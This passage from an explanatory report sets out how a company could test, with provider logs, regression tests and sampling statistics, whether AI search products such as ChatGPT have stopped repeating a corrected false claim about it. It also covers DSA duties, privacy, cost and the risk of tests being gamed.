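Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers, so its figures are based on less data. Even on the same day, two ChatGPT runs shared only 15% of their cited pages. The engine could therefore miss a copy of the blogger's false post this week and retrieve it next month.

The model can also change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that providers make many updates without announcing them, so a model with the same name may behave differently a month later.

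An outsider might reasonably test on the day of the reported fix, then after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks, and again after each major model release. With 50 wordings, two languages and three products, each round has 300 answers, or 100 per product. If none of them repeat the false claim, the tester can conclude at best that each product repeats it less than about 3% of the time. At a minute per answer, the first six rounds would take 30 hours. A small firm could start with 60 varied questions on the engine its customers use most, which would take an hour.

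A language model could sort the answers first, but it isn't accurate enough to work alone. The model that scored answers for Chen, Lin and colleagues disagreed with human reviewers on 6.5% of a sample. That rate is far too high when the tester is looking for a claim that appears in 1% of answers. A person should read every answer the model flags and a sample of the rest.

### What only the provider can supply

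Company X can test only the questions it thinks of, while the provider can search whatever real user questions it has kept. The provider could use its logs to count how often the claim appeared before and after the fix, and to find when it last appeared. If 4,000 real answers about company X contained no mention of the lawsuit, the upper limit for p would be below 0.1%.

The provider also knows what it changed. If it excluded the blogger's post from retrieval, company X should look for copies on other sites. If it added a filter, company X needs to know when the filter expires.

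Regression tests are questions that engineers ask again after every change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. For each upheld complaint, the provider could save the test questions and ask them of every new model before release, and after major changes to search or the standing instructions. If the false claim reappeared, the provider could block it before customers saw it.

Finally, company X needs a dated confirmation from the provider. It might state that the provider received the complaint on 3 March, excluded the post on 5 March, cleared the saved copies on 6 March and found the last false answer in its logs that afternoon. It should also name the products and languages it covers. A bank that refused company X a loan could then see that the provider had accepted the complaint.

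### Does anyone require or publish correction times?

Nobody seems to require or publish how long an AI answer takes, after notice, to stop repeating a false claim for good. EU rules come closest. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Its search function now needs risk assessments, independent audits, data access for outsiders and transparency reports. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

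None of these duties sets a deadline for correcting a false answer. The Act requires hosting services to report the median time they take to act on notices of illegal content, but the Munich judges didn't accept that Google was merely hosting its overviews.

OpenAI promises to respond to queries under the Act "in a timely and proportionate manner" but gives no number of days. The main figures on its *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for user data and reports of child exploitation. The average it publishes for correction requests in California measures only response time. Another provider or a country outside the EU may have a relevant rule or figure that isn't widely known.

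*Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health chatbots, argues that regulators should make developers give researchers large-scale access to the versions that consumers use. That access would solve much of company X's problem in testing whether a correction has held. Auditors or researchers could also use it to ask for correction records.

### Privacy, cost and gaming

Logs contain other people's questions, and company X has no right to know who asked about it. But the company needs only counts and dates, such as "212 answers in March, none since 4 April". If very few people asked about John Smith, the provider could report "fewer than 10". The provider should save the counts and delete the text on its usual schedule, because keeping conversations for months to prove a correction would create a new privacy risk.

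Cost is a weaker objection for a large provider. If it had upheld 1,500 complaints and saved 300 questions for each, a full regression test would take 450,000 answers and cost $4,500 at a hypothetical price of one cent per answer. Staff time would cost more. If the sorting model wrongly flagged 2% of the answers, people would have to read 9,000 of them, which would take 150 hours at one minute each. A small provider might have to test fewer questions per complaint.

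Gaming the test is harder to prevent, because a provider that knows the questions could fix the answers to those and leave other wordings alone, much as Google removed the overviews for two liver-test searches but not for a third. The tester should therefore keep some questions secret and write new ones for each round. Questions written by researchers may also be too easy. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues got more stable answers to questions they wrote themselves than to questions from existing collections. Company X could add questions that its customers have asked.

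A complainant can also mislead by publishing only the false answers. Someone who asks 3,000 questions has about a 95% chance of seeing at least once a false claim that appears in one answer out of 1,000, and could then publish only that answer. Both sides should agree in advance on the number of checks and the mix of questions, and the tester should report all the answers, including those without the false claim.
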